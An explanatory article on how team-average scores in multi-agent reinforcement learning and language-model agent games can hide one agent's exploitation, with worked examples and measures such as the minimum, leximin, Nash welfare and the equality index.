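# How a good team average can hide the exploitation of one agent

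## Agents, returns and team scores

A multi-agent system is a set of programs that act in a shared environment, where what each program obtains depends on what the others do. Much of the evidence about such systems comes from games in which agents learn by trial and error, an approach called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Newer work includes agents whose behaviour a language model writes or controls. In both cases, researchers usually report the group's performance as a single number, either the total reward or the average per agent.

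A team's average score can rise while one member gets nothing. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five agents in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Agents that learned only from their own rewards averaged about 50 points each. When each agent also received a bonus for the others' rewards, the average rose to 306, but the lowest-scoring agent finished with 0. Why doesn't the team's score show this outcome, and which measurements do? What else must an evaluator know before saying that some agents exploited another?

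### Policies, episodes and returns

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. It assigns a probability to each action a given an observation o, written π(a | o). In a learned agent, a neural network computes these probabilities, though in some recent work the policy is an ordinary program that a language model wrote. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, for example 1,000 time steps in Clean Up. At each step an agent receives a reward, which may be zero or negative, and its return R is the sum of its rewards over the episode.

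During training, agents usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards, whereas published scores normally give the plain sum. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses the common form of discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With the γ of 0.99 that Mohamed and colleagues use, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an apple now. This discounting alone makes a learner less inclined to do work whose shared benefits come later, such as cleaning.

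A seed is a number that fixes the random events of a run, so that two policies can face the same conditions. "Eight seeds" can mean eight different groups of agents or eight games played by the same group. Mohamed and colleagues train eight times from scratch, and each seed produces a new group of five agents. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, uses a set of seeds to evaluate each program written by a language model, so the seeds change the games but not the policy.

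The team mean is the average return over all n agents in the game:

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Some common scores are rescaled versions of the team mean. Mohamed and colleagues report the sum of the agents' returns, which they call collective return. Gallego reports efficiency, which is that sum divided by the number of time steps. With ten agents and 1,000 steps, an efficiency of 3.20 corresponds to a team mean of 320. A pooled score is any single number obtained by averaging over agents, partners, scenarios or runs.

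Evaluators often care about one policy, called the tested policy. Every other agent in the game is a partner, whether it helps or competes and whether or not its return counts toward the score. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a large suite of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. Agents that run the tested policy are called focal agents. The others come from a background population of partners that the evaluator supplies and that the tested policy did not train with. The main score averages over the focal agents only. In the five-agent Clean Up groups, by contrast, all the agents learned together and all count toward the score.

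### Shared and individual reward

Only some games give each agent its own return. In a game with shared reward, every agent receives the same reward at every step, so all returns are equal and comparing them cannot reveal unequal treatment. To detect it, an evaluator has to look at which agents did the work, suffered the losses or took the risks.

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, worked this way with a simulated resuscitation. Three agents with different skills fetch a board, place it under the patient, compress the chest and give rescue breaths, and all three receive the same reward for each completed step. The researchers count the tasks w that each agent completes and compute Jain's fairness index:

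(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (n × (w₁² + … + wₙ²))

The index is 1 when all agents do equal work and 1/n when one of n agents does everything. Agents trained with QMIX, a standard algorithm for shared-reward games, succeeded 83% of the time with an index of 0.33, the minimum for three agents. A mean at the minimum is inconsistent with the reported spread of 0.10 unless episodes with no completed task were counted as zeros, so it is safer to conclude that one agent did most of the work than that it did all of it. When training included a constraint on workload, success was 86% and the index was 0.93. The two teams' success rates differ by only three percentage points, although they divided the work very differently.

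Counting tasks is one of several ways to measure fairness among agents. *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025) uses a Gini index of the number of subtasks per agent, which is 0 when the subtasks are evenly divided, and adds a second term for tasks that go to agents with the wrong skills.

Roles can matter too. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, studied pursuers that chase an evader, with a reward of 50 for a capture and −0.1 for every step without one. The pursuers learned to coordinate when they shared a reward, but not when they were rewarded individually. With the shared reward, most of them ended up shepherding the evader towards one designated capturer. Grupen and colleagues call this unfair because they credit each agent with its own contribution to the team's reward, and define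 a team as exactly fair only if that contribution is independent of the agent's identity. The shepherds lose no reward, so the unfairness they describe is in credit and role.

In a game with individual rewards, each agent collects its own, so returns can differ. The extreme case is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The total return is then zero whatever the agents do, which is why Agapiou and colleagues reject it as a score for their whole suite. Most of their games have mixed incentives, where agents can gain together or at each other's expense. A good average and a bad individual outcome most easily occur together in these mixed games.

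Training can make the two kinds of game harder to tell apart. The Clean Up agents with the bonus played a game with individual rewards but learned from a signal that included other agents' rewards. A cleaner does well on that signal when its partners eat, but its return of 0 counts only the game's own reward.

### Three games with individual rewards

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, A and B, who each choose to cooperate or to defect. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one round can end in four ways:

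| Choices | Return of A | Return of B | Team mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If the players meet once, or for a known finite number of rounds, mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, even though both players would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general conditions for the game as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, where T is the temptation to defect (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment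 for mutual defection (1) and S is the "sucker" payoff (0). The last condition, here 6 > 5, means that players who take turns defecting score less than players who always cooperate. When nobody knows how long the game will last, cooperation and extortion strategies both become feasible. Extortion strategies hold a partner to the smaller share of the gains.

Clean Up extends the problem over time and space. In the original version, by Hughes and colleagues, five agents move on a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples regrow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate body of water, and they stop growing when the waste passes a certain level. Each episode starts just beyond that level, so somebody has to clean before anybody can eat. Cleaning itself earns no reward. An agent earns more by staying among the apples while others clean, but if every agent stays there, nobody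 earns anything. Hughes and colleagues checked this by preventing some agents from cleaning and comparing their returns with those of the remaining cleaners.

How to read a low return depends on details that differ between studies. In Mohamed and colleagues' version, cleaning carries no penalty, so an agent that only cleans ends with a return of 0. In Gallego's ten-agent version, each use of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, so a full-time cleaner ends well below 0.

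Escape Room reduces the same conflict to a few steps. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with N agents, a lever and a door that opens only if M agents pull the lever. An agent that leaves through the open door earns 10. In the original, any change of position carries a penalty of 1; Mohamed and colleagues penalize only the agents at the lever, and the later examples use their rule. They set M to half the group, rounded up, and let an episode run for at most five steps. With five agents, three must lose 1 each so that two can earn 10 each, and the best possible total is 20 − 3 = 17. An agent that learns only from its own reward finds that pulling the lever never benefits it, so a group of such agents stays where it is and earns about 0.

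In Clean Up, the agents can in principle share both the cleaning and the eating within an episode, whereas every successful episode of Escape Room leaves at least one agent at −1. This matters for any measure of the worst-off agent, because agents in Escape Room can even out their returns only by taking turns across episodes. If each of the five agents spent three of every five episodes at the lever and two at the door, its average return would be 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 10 = 3.4.

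### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, copies of one policy fill every seat. In cross-play, different policies play together, usually from separate training runs or different developers. A prisoner's dilemma policy that always defects earns 1 per round against its own copy and 5 against a partner that always cooperates. It therefore looks weak in self-play but successful in this cross-play pairing, where it gains by exploiting its partner.

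Copies of one policy can behave differently. In Gallego's experiments, a single Python program controls all ten agents, but it takes the agent's number as an input and can give each number a different job. When the goal was total production, the resulting programs used fixed roles, with some agents always cleaning. The agents that lose under this arrangement run the same code as those that gain. Gallego notes that sharing a program replaces the dilemma between self-interested agents with a problem of coordination and scheduling. An unequal result in self-play is good evidence of how a program divides work among its copies, but only weak evidence of how it would treat agents running a different program.

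Mohamed and colleagues' groups fall between these cases. Each of the five agents has its own network, so their policies differ, but they all trained together. Agents trained this way can adapt so closely to one another that their success doesn't transfer to other partners, which is why Agapiou and colleagues insist on testing agents with unfamiliar partners.

### Inequality, harm and exploitation

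A low return for one agent may reflect unequal returns, harm or exploitation. Returns are unequal when agents in the same game finish with different returns, whatever the cause. The tested policy harms an agent when that agent's expected return is lower than under a stated baseline, such as the same game with a reference policy instead. The tested policy exploits a partner when it gains through the partner's loss or by leaving the partner an unfairly small share.

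In the prisoner's dilemma, harm can occur without inequality. When both players defect, their returns are equal, but each gets 1 instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation would have given, so both are harmed relative to that baseline. When one player defects against a cooperator, that move raises the defector's return from 3 to 5 and lowers the cooperator's from 3 to 0. This outcome is both unequal and harmful, and it is the game's clearest candidate for exploitation. Hughes and colleagues use "exploited" for this position, a cooperator among defectors, in their definition of a social dilemma. They define the term by payoffs, so applying it requires no finding about what the defectors learned or why.

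The size of a harm depends on the baseline it is measured against. In Escape Room, an agent that always pulls the lever is 1 worse off than if no one moved, and 4.4 worse off than if the agents took turns.

In the Clean Up case, the agents were clearly unequal, since the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. It is much less clear that the poorest agent was harmed. It averaged 5.4 without the bonus, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.8, and 0 with the bonus. That drop is small, and because the researchers trained the two groups separately, the figures do not track the same agent across both conditions. It is also unclear whether the eaters exploited the cleaners, because the cleaners' own training rewarded them when others ate, and that alone might have kept them at the river.

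An "exploitation signature" is a pattern in the per-agent results that suggests exploitation, such as a tested policy's return rising in the same games where one partner's return falls. The phrase has no standard technical definition.

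## How an average hides one agent's loss

When a new policy changes the agents' returns, the change in the team mean is the average of the individual changes. If Δᵢ is agent i's return with the tested policy minus its return under the baseline, then

change in team mean = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

One agent's loss is a single negative term in this sum, so the mean still rises whenever the other agents together gain more than that agent loses.

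Suppose that agents A, B, C and D each earn 10 under the baseline, and a developer then puts the tested policy in seat A:

| Agent | Baseline | Tested policy in seat A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 19 | +9 |
| B | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| C | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| D | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Team mean | 10 | 12 | +2 |

The team mean rises by 20% even though D loses half its return. The mean would be the same if all four agents earned 12 each, but tracking the lowest return would reveal D's loss. The table doesn't show that A took anything from D. A, B and C gain 13 between them and D loses only 5, so at least 8 of their gain must come from somewhere else.

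If A takes 5 from D, the returns are 15, 10, 10 and 5, and the mean stays at 10. An evaluator who looked only at the mean would conclude that the new policy made no difference. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four language-model agents draw on a shared resource. When the agents had equal power, all six models tested scored at least 0.978 on a payoff-equality measure. Other variants gave one agent a dominant position. In the variant with the largest effect, dominant agents running GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, took 95.5% of the remaining pool. If four agents divide 100 units, the mean is 25 whether each takes 25 or one takes 95.5 and the others get 1.5 each. Averaging over models also hides how much they differ. Equality fell by 20.5% on average in this variant, but by 4.2% for o3 and 44.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

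A loss also becomes harder to see as the team grows, because one agent's loss of L lowers the mean by only L/n. In a team of 20, if one agent loses 5 and the other 19 gain 1 each, the mean rises by (19 − 5)/20 = 0.7. To cancel a loss of 5, the other agents must gain about 1.67 each in a team of four, but only about 0.26 each in a team of 20. If nobody else gains, the mean of the larger team drops by 0.25, which could easily be too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

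A group's total output can rise because some of its agents have been removed. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents to collect apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. As the agents learned to harvest faster, they depleted the apples, and their total harvest fell to less than half its starting level. They then learned to use the beam on one another, and the harvest recovered to slightly above where it began because fewer agents were picking at any one time. The removed agents lost harvesting time while the group's total rose. All the agents could use the beam, so this doesn't show that the same ones always lost. When only one of twelve agents had the beam, it kept the others out of a territory and collected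 more apples than they did. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track a system with mixed incentives, and they report equality alongside total output.

### Scores that leave partners out

If A is the only focal agent in the example, the Melting Pot score rises from 10 to 19, and the other three agents' returns don't count toward it. The score can rise even when the team's total return falls. For example, if two focal agents go from 10 to 14 while their two partners go from 10 to 5, the focal score rises by 4 but the team mean drops from 10 to 9.5. A later contest built on Melting Pot also scored only the focal agents.

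Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) use the same measure in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* because they think an agent should maximise the average reward of its own copies. That goal makes sense for the policy's owner, but it doesn't account for what happens to everyone else. Agapiou and colleagues suggest the background population's average return as a secondary measure, since harm to those partners may indicate how the agents would affect people. This is an improvement, but an average can still hide one agent's loss. In the example, D loses 5, but the mean for B, C and D falls by only 0.33, from 10 to 9.67. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest measuring inequality within the background population, which would come closer to revealing D's loss.

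Teams of language-model agents often receive only a grade for the finished work, with no individual returns. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) examines such grades for teams whose members hold private information. Changing the lead agent altered the grade significantly, whereas changing the specialists under the same lead produced about as many wins as losses. Longer deliverables earned higher grades regardless of what the specialists did, and false claims about availability did not affect the grade. Such a grade mostly measures the lead agent, so it is unlikely to reveal harm to the other agents.

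### Averages over partner types

Evaluators usually test a policy with several kinds of partner and average the results. Suppose four kinds are equally common and the tested policy changes their returns by +3, +3, +3 and −5. The average change is +1, although partners of the last kind lose in every game. If that kind makes up only 5% of the test games, its loss of 5 lowers the average by 0.25. How much the harm lowers the average therefore depends on the mix of partners the evaluator chose. Villin and colleagues similarly point out that training with a uniform mix of partners optimises performance only for that mix.

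*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which maximising an average can mean always failing with one teammate. Two agents each grab one of two objects at the same time, and they succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. A policy that always takes the second object succeeds every time with the first teammate and never with the other. A policy that picks at random succeeds half the time with each. If the two teammates are equally common, both policies average 0.5. If the teammate who takes the first object appears in 90% of games, always taking the second averages 0.9, while picking at random still averages 0.5. The policy with the best average then always fails with the rarer teammate. Both agents share the reward in this game, so the policy doesn't profit from the failure,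 but averaging works the same way when rewards are individual.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) found a practical version of this in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game with shared reward. They wrote tests for particular situations, such as a partner who stands still or insists on delivering the soup. None of the agents they trained with deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Training from more varied starting positions raised the test scores but lowered the average reward, so a developer who chose by the average would have rejected the more robust agent.

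Current benchmarks for language models also average over different skills. The overall score in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) is the mean of eight dimension scores. If a model improved from 0.80 to 0.90 on seven dimensions and fell from 0.80 to 0.30 on the eighth, its overall score would rise to 0.825. In the benchmark's tests of handling conflict, a model scores 0 for giving in. A model could therefore give in much more often and still move up the ranking if it improved on other dimensions.

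### Rescaled scenarios

Returns in different games have different scales, so evaluators often rescale them before averaging. Agapiou and colleagues use

score = (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

where R_low is usually the return of an agent that acts at random, and R_high is usually the return of an agent trained directly on that test scenario. Suppose the gap between the two is 200 in one scenario and 10 in another. If the tested agents lose 20 in the first and gain 2 in the second, their scores change by −0.10 and +0.20. The average rises by 0.05 although they lost ten times as many points as they gained.

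Some rescaling is reasonable because points in different games aren't directly comparable. But with this formula, how much a loss in one game counts against a gain in another depends partly on how badly a random agent does. If the random agent's return is −90 and the best return is 10, for instance, a policy that earns 0 scores 0.9. In a game called Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained policy appeared to perform well, but when the researchers watched the policies play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

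### Shuffled labels

Per-agent results are useful only if each label follows the same agent across episodes. Suppose the A–B–C–D outcome repeats over thousands of episodes, but the game assigns agents to seats at random and the log records only the seats. Each seat then averages 12, so the team looks equal even though D earns 5 every time. The log would look the same if the agents took turns earning 5, in which case each agent would average 12 and none would lose in the long run. Randomising seats is still good practice, because otherwise an advantage of the seat can be mistaken for an advantage of the policy, but the evaluator has to record which agent sat where.

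Averaging over training runs can cause the same problem. In the pursuit games of Grupen and colleagues, one pursuer becomes the capturer only during training. If three teams were trained separately, the capturer might be agent 1 in one team, agent 2 in another and agent 3 in the last. If the capturer made 90% of the captures in each team and each teammate made 5%, each agent number would average 33% across the three teams. Grupen and colleagues measure fairness by the mutual information between rewards and agent identity, meaning how much one learns about the rewards from knowing which agent is which. If identities were randomly shuffled, this measure would be zero however unequal the team was.

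### Training on the summed reward

When a developer trains agents on the sum of their rewards, a point counts the same whoever receives it. In the A–B–C–D example, going back to the baseline would restore D's 5 points but lower the sum by 8, so training discourages it. Moving points from A to D leaves the sum unchanged, so training doesn't encourage that either. Training on the sum corrects an agent's loss only when the correction also raises the total, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives the highest total.

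Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, give a formula that covers the cases between selfish and fully shared reward:

training reward = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × average over all agents

The three weights add up to 1. With ω = 1 and five agents, an apple adds 0.2 to every agent's training reward no matter who eats it. Raising ψ makes the apple worth more to the agent that eats it. Radke and colleagues found that some mixtures with partly selfish or team-level goals produced high equality and over 30% more reward than fully shared goals did. So training on the mean is not always the best way to raise the mean, let alone to protect the worst-off agent. Agapiou and colleagues found that agents trained on the average return did worse than selfish ones across the whole suite, but were the only ones that learned to do significantly better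 than random in Clean Up.

The inequality can be large. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) compares selfish and altruistic populations of agents trained to harvest apples in groups of five. In the altruistic populations, each agent's training reward included a penalty for departing from a target in which all the reward goes to others. These populations earned a reward of 1,552.7 per episode, against 587.6 for the selfish ones, but their equality score was 0.29 against 0.90, on a scale where 0 means that one agent gets everything. Most of the altruists supported the group while a few collected the apples.

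The equality score, 1 minus the Gini coefficient, also gives an upper bound on the poorest agent's return, because the lowest return can't exceed the score times the average. The altruists averaged about 311 each, but the poorest earned at most about 90, less than the average selfish agent, who earned about 118. McKee and colleagues warn that collective return "can mask high levels of inequality" and use the median return instead. The median works well when most agents get little, as here, but not when only one does. For A, B, C and D, it rises from 10 to 12, just as the mean does.

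### When the mean is the right measure

The mean tracks the team's total output, which is what matters in many applications. If one company owns all four agents and bears all their costs, it absorbs D's loss and is better off with 48 points than with 40. Requiring equal outcomes can also reduce output. Grupen and colleagues made their pursuers share one policy that responds identically to identical situations. This evened out the captures, but the success rate fell steeply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9 times the evader's, because slow pursuers need some teammates to herd the evader while another catches it.

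The mean is also a good target when the agents that gain compensate those that lose. If A gives D 5 points, the returns become 14, 12, 12 and 10, and nobody is worse off than under the baseline. Such a transfer is possible whenever the mean rises and agents can share reward. But A has to actually make the transfer, and the mean is 12 whether or not it does.

The lowest return is also a noisier measure than the team mean. If four agents have independent, normally distributed returns with the same average and a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation is 0.5s for the team mean and about 0.7s for the lowest return. The lowest return in an episode is also typically about 1.03s below that average, even though no agent is at a disadvantage. Returns within one game are rarely independent, so the exact figures will differ, but an evaluator who looks at the lowest return in each episode will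 see one agent apparently losing out even when the team is fair.

In many simple games the choice of measure makes no difference. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built as a two-player game. It compared the sum of the payoffs with two measures that give weight to the worse-off player, and all three gave the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios. Every disagreement came from Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down but both do worst if neither does. The measures disagreed in roughly four in ten of the Chicken scenarios. For example, the sum is 6 whether both players back down and get 3 each, or one holds firm and gets 5 while the other backs down and gets 1. The paper's main results use only the sum, so in a tie like this a model gets full credit for either outcome.

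## Measures that follow the worst-off agent

The simplest correction is to report the lowest return next to the average:

minimum = the smallest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ

In the A–B–C–D example, the team mean rises from 10 to 12, but the minimum falls from 10 to 5. The maximin rule is to choose the policy with the higher minimum. Gallego calls the minimum "Rawlsian" welfare, and so do Cobben and colleagues. The name refers to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off.

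The minimum ignores every agent except the worst-off. Returns of 5, 5, 5 and 5 have the same minimum as 5, 12, 12 and 19, although three of the agents get much less in the first set. Leximin breaks such ties by sorting each set of returns from lowest to highest and comparing the lowest values, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. It ranks 5, 12, 12 and 19 above 5, 5, 5 and 5 because the second value is higher. Leximin is still a severe rule, because any gain for the worst-off agent outweighs any loss for the others. For example, it ranks 5.1 for each of the four agents above 5, 12, 12 and 19.

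Nash welfare is a compromise between the mean and the minimum:

Nash welfare = the n-th root of R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

For a fixed total, this geometric mean is highest when all returns are equal, and it drops to zero if any agent gets nothing. But it can rise while an agent loses. In the example, the tested policy multiplies A's return by 1.9 and B's and C's by 1.2, but halves D's. The product of these four factors is 1.37, so Nash welfare rises from 10 to about 10.8. With the other three returns unchanged, D's would have to fall below about 3.7 before Nash welfare fell below the baseline of 10.

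The equality index used by Perolat and colleagues, which Gallego adopts, measures how far apart the returns are:

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n × sum of all returns)

This equality measure is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. If no return is negative, it runs from 1/n, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all returns are equal. In the example, the differences within the six pairs add up to 42 points. The formula counts each pair twice, so equality is 1 − 84/384 = 0.78, down from 1.

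Here are the baseline, the tested policy and two other sets of returns for comparison:

| Returns | Mean | Minimum | Nash welfare | Equality | Rank by leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 19, 12, 12, 5 | 12 | 5 | 10.8 | 0.78 | 2 |
| 30, 20, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 11.1 | 0.63 | 3 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Nash welfare ranks the four sets in the same order as the mean does, with the set 30, 20, 5 and 5 at the top. Using it instead of the mean would therefore not protect the worst-off agent in this example.

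The last row shows the problem that philosophers call levelling down: equality can become perfect because the better-off agents lose some of their return, with no benefit to anyone. Cutting A, B and C to 5 raises the equality index from 0.78 to 1 but leaves the minimum unchanged, since D still has 5. Levelling down is therefore a serious objection to using the index alone, but a much weaker one to using the minimum. Multiplying the index by the mean also reduces the problem. The product is the average return of the poorer of two agents drawn at random (the same agent may be drawn twice). It is 10 for the baseline, 9.4 for the tested policy and 5 when everyone has 5.

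### Fixed and rotating roles

With more than one episode, an evaluator can either average the lowest return from each episode, or average each agent's returns across episodes and take the lowest average. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose two agents take turns, so that in each episode one gets a return of 20 and the other gets 0. The lowest return in every episode is 0, so the average of the per-episode minimum is 0. Each agent averages 10 over time, so the minimum of the long-run averages is 10. If one agent instead gets 20 every time and the other always gets 0, both measures are 0. Only the minimum of the long-run averages distinguishes taking turns from having a fixed victim. The average of the per-episode minimum is never higher than the minimum of the long-run averages, and it is also lower when returns fluctuate by chance.

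In Escape Room, taking the minimum return in each episode before averaging ranks doing nothing above success, because the lowest return is 0 when nobody moves and −1 in every successful episode. The minimum of the long-run averages ranks perfect rotation first, at 3.4, but still ranks doing nothing (0) above success with fixed roles (−1). A low minimum may only reflect that some agent has to take the low-return role for the group to achieve anything.

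Nash welfare ranks these outcomes more sensibly, but it is a geometric mean, which doesn't work with negative numbers, so it needs an adjustment. Mohamed and colleagues add 5 to each agent's average return in this game, then add 1, take the geometric mean and subtract 1. The result is 5 if nobody moves, about 7.0 with fixed roles and 8.4 with perfect rotation. These numbers depend on the choice of 5, whose only justification is that it keeps the returns positive.

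Mohamed and colleagues base all their welfare measures on long-run averages, which they can do because each agent keeps the same number throughout a run. They also record how often each agent gets out through the door. They count the lever role as shared only if every agent has a positive average return and the standard deviation of these exit rates is below 0.20. In the main experiments, every group that learned to escape left the same agents at the lever in every episode. The researchers then gave agents a ledger of everyone's estimated returns in past episodes, which reduced the value of further gains to an agent already ahead. This spread the burden of the lever among the agents, but the groups achieved about a quarter of the optimum because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was.

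Long-run averages make sense when the same agents keep meeting. A partner that meets the tested policy only once has no later episode to make up for a bad one. Even agents that keep meeting can wait too long for their turn at the higher reward. If A gets 20 per episode for 500 episodes while B gets 0, and they then swap for another 500, both average 10, but over most stretches of 100 episodes one of them gets nothing.

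*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies turn-taking with a repeated race to a jar of honey. An agent that reaches the jar alone gets 100. If several but not all of the agents arrive together, each gets a small fixed share, such as 100/n. If all of them arrive together, nobody gets anything. The best arrangement is for the agents to take turns winning alone.

Reward fairness, a common measure for such games, divides the smallest total payoff by the largest. The version used here leaves out agents with no payoff, since otherwise the ratio would be 0 whenever a single agent was shut out. It therefore cannot detect exclusion. If five agents collect 100, 98, 0, 0 and 0, reward fairness is 0.98, while the minimum is 0 and the equality index is 0.40.

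Papadopoulos and colleagues propose a set of measures that look at every stretch of n consecutive episodes. Their main one gives each stretch the score

(f / τ)² × (average share of the other agents that stayed away from the jar)

where f is the number of different agents that reached the jar and τ is the total number of arrivals. The second factor is 1 if one agent arrives alone in every episode and 0 if all n always arrive together. With three agents, a stretch in which B wins, C wins and then A and B tie has f = 3 and τ = 4. The agents stayed away 5 times out of a possible 6, so the score is (3/4)² × 5/6 = 0.47. Perfect turn-taking scores 1.

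The researchers tested groups of Q-learning agents, which keep a table of how valuable each action has been in each situation. Five agents that could see who won the previous episode had a reward fairness of 0.962 but a turn-taking score of only 0.062. That score was 74% lower than the 0.243 for agents that acted at random, which was close to the 0.244 that the researchers calculated from probability theory. Random play also scored 0.927 on a similar ratio of wins, so a high ratio is not evidence that agents have learned to share. The turn-taking score typically rose early in training, while the agents were still trying actions at random, and fell as they settled into fixed habits.

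The low score doesn't show that some agents were shutting others out. On a related measure of sole wins, a group of five in which one agent won alone every time would score 0.2, but the trained group scored only 0.099. Many episodes must therefore have had no sole winner, and a collision between all the agents leaves them all worse off. Q-learning with a table is also one of the simplest methods available. The researchers got almost the same result with a neural-network version for three agents (0.126, against 0.134 for the table and 0.359 for random play), but they leave open whether better methods would do well. The flaw in the ratio does carry over to other settings, because it follows from the ratio's definition, whatever the learner.

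### Sharing the work in Clean Up

Mohamed and colleagues' Clean Up experiments show how much the choice of measure can matter when a developer picks between trained agents. The experiments mainly tested whether agents can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then uses that learned model to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. If eating an apple earned it 1, it assumes that its partner also gets 1 for eating an apple.

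These estimates then feed into a social preference, which changes what the agent tries to achieve. A benevolent agent gets a bonus when the others do well. An inequity-averse agent pays a penalty for being behind the others and another for being ahead:

penalty = α × (average amount by which others are ahead) + β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead of others)

The researchers tuned each type of agent on three seeds, then trained the chosen versions from scratch on eight new seeds. For comparison, they trained agents that had the same preferences but could see the others' true rewards.

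The benevolent agents that saw true rewards, the group described at the start, were the most productive, but their poorest member ended with nothing. They collected 1,530 apples, and the richest agent ate a third of them while cleaning almost nothing. Their Nash welfare was only 70, compared with an average return of 306. (It was not 0 because the formula adds 1 to each return.) So Nash welfare can reveal a neglected agent when that agent's return is close to zero, although it did not reveal D's loss of half.

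The poorest member earned much more with two kinds of agent that relied on their own estimates, 83 in one case and 84 in the other. In both cases, however, the roles remained fixed, and the two poorest agents still did most of the cleaning.

Inequity-averse agents that used their own estimates and also predicted what each partner was likely to earn next had the most even result. Each of the five ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Sharing the work gave them a high Nash welfare of 270, the same as their average return. Their total was about 12% lower than the most productive group's, so they were not all equally poor.

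Looking ahead seems to have mattered because past rewards make a cleaner look worse off than it is. An agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that has been cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Mohamed and colleagues think this explains why inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards did badly. With a strong penalty for being ahead, those agents stopped eating altogether.

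The 12% gap in Clean Up can't be attributed to fairness alone, because the two groups differ in the information they receive and in whether they look ahead, as well as in their preferences. The even division is also fragile. When agents could see only a 15 × 15 window around themselves, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed because of the look-ahead. Under this restriction, benevolent agents that used their own estimates and had a memory divided the returns best.

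The choice of measure determined which design looked best. Among all the versions of Clean Up agents that the researchers tuned, agents that saw true rewards had the highest total return, while agents that used their own estimates had the highest Nash welfare. In Commons Harvest, a game about leaving enough apples to regrow, the agents with true rewards again produced the most, but nearly all the extra apples went to one agent, and their Nash welfare was lower than that of ordinary selfish agents. The highest Nash welfare in this game came from a control group whose training ignored the other agents entirely, so a good welfare score doesn't prove that agents took their partners into account.

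### Optimising for the lowest return

Gallego's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the goal, because the same system optimised either total output or the minimum for any one agent. In this system, one language model writes a Python program that controls all ten agents in Clean Up, sees how the program performed and revises it. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, can change the first model's instructions, feedback, library of helper functions and number of revisions. It keeps a change only if the resulting program scores higher on seeds set aside for evaluation.

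Two models took turns as the program writer, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each had two runs with each goal, which makes eight runs in total. The lowest return is the minimum of the agents' averages over the evaluation seeds, so it would expose an agent that always had the same bad job. Averages over the runs were:

| Program writer | Goal | Team mean | Equality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
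| Gemini | Starting point | 193 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini | Total output | 320 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini | Minimum | 316 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Sonnet | Starting point | 86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Sonnet | Total output | 312 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Sonnet | Minimum | 257 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the goal was total output, the team mean rose sharply with both models, but the worst-off agent lost more than before. The equality index also rose, from 0.17 to 0.55 with Gemini. It can rise in this way because it divides the gaps between agents by the team's total, so the same gaps count for less when the total is higher. An evaluator who reported only the mean and the equality index would have missed the worst-off agent's fall from −159 to −211.

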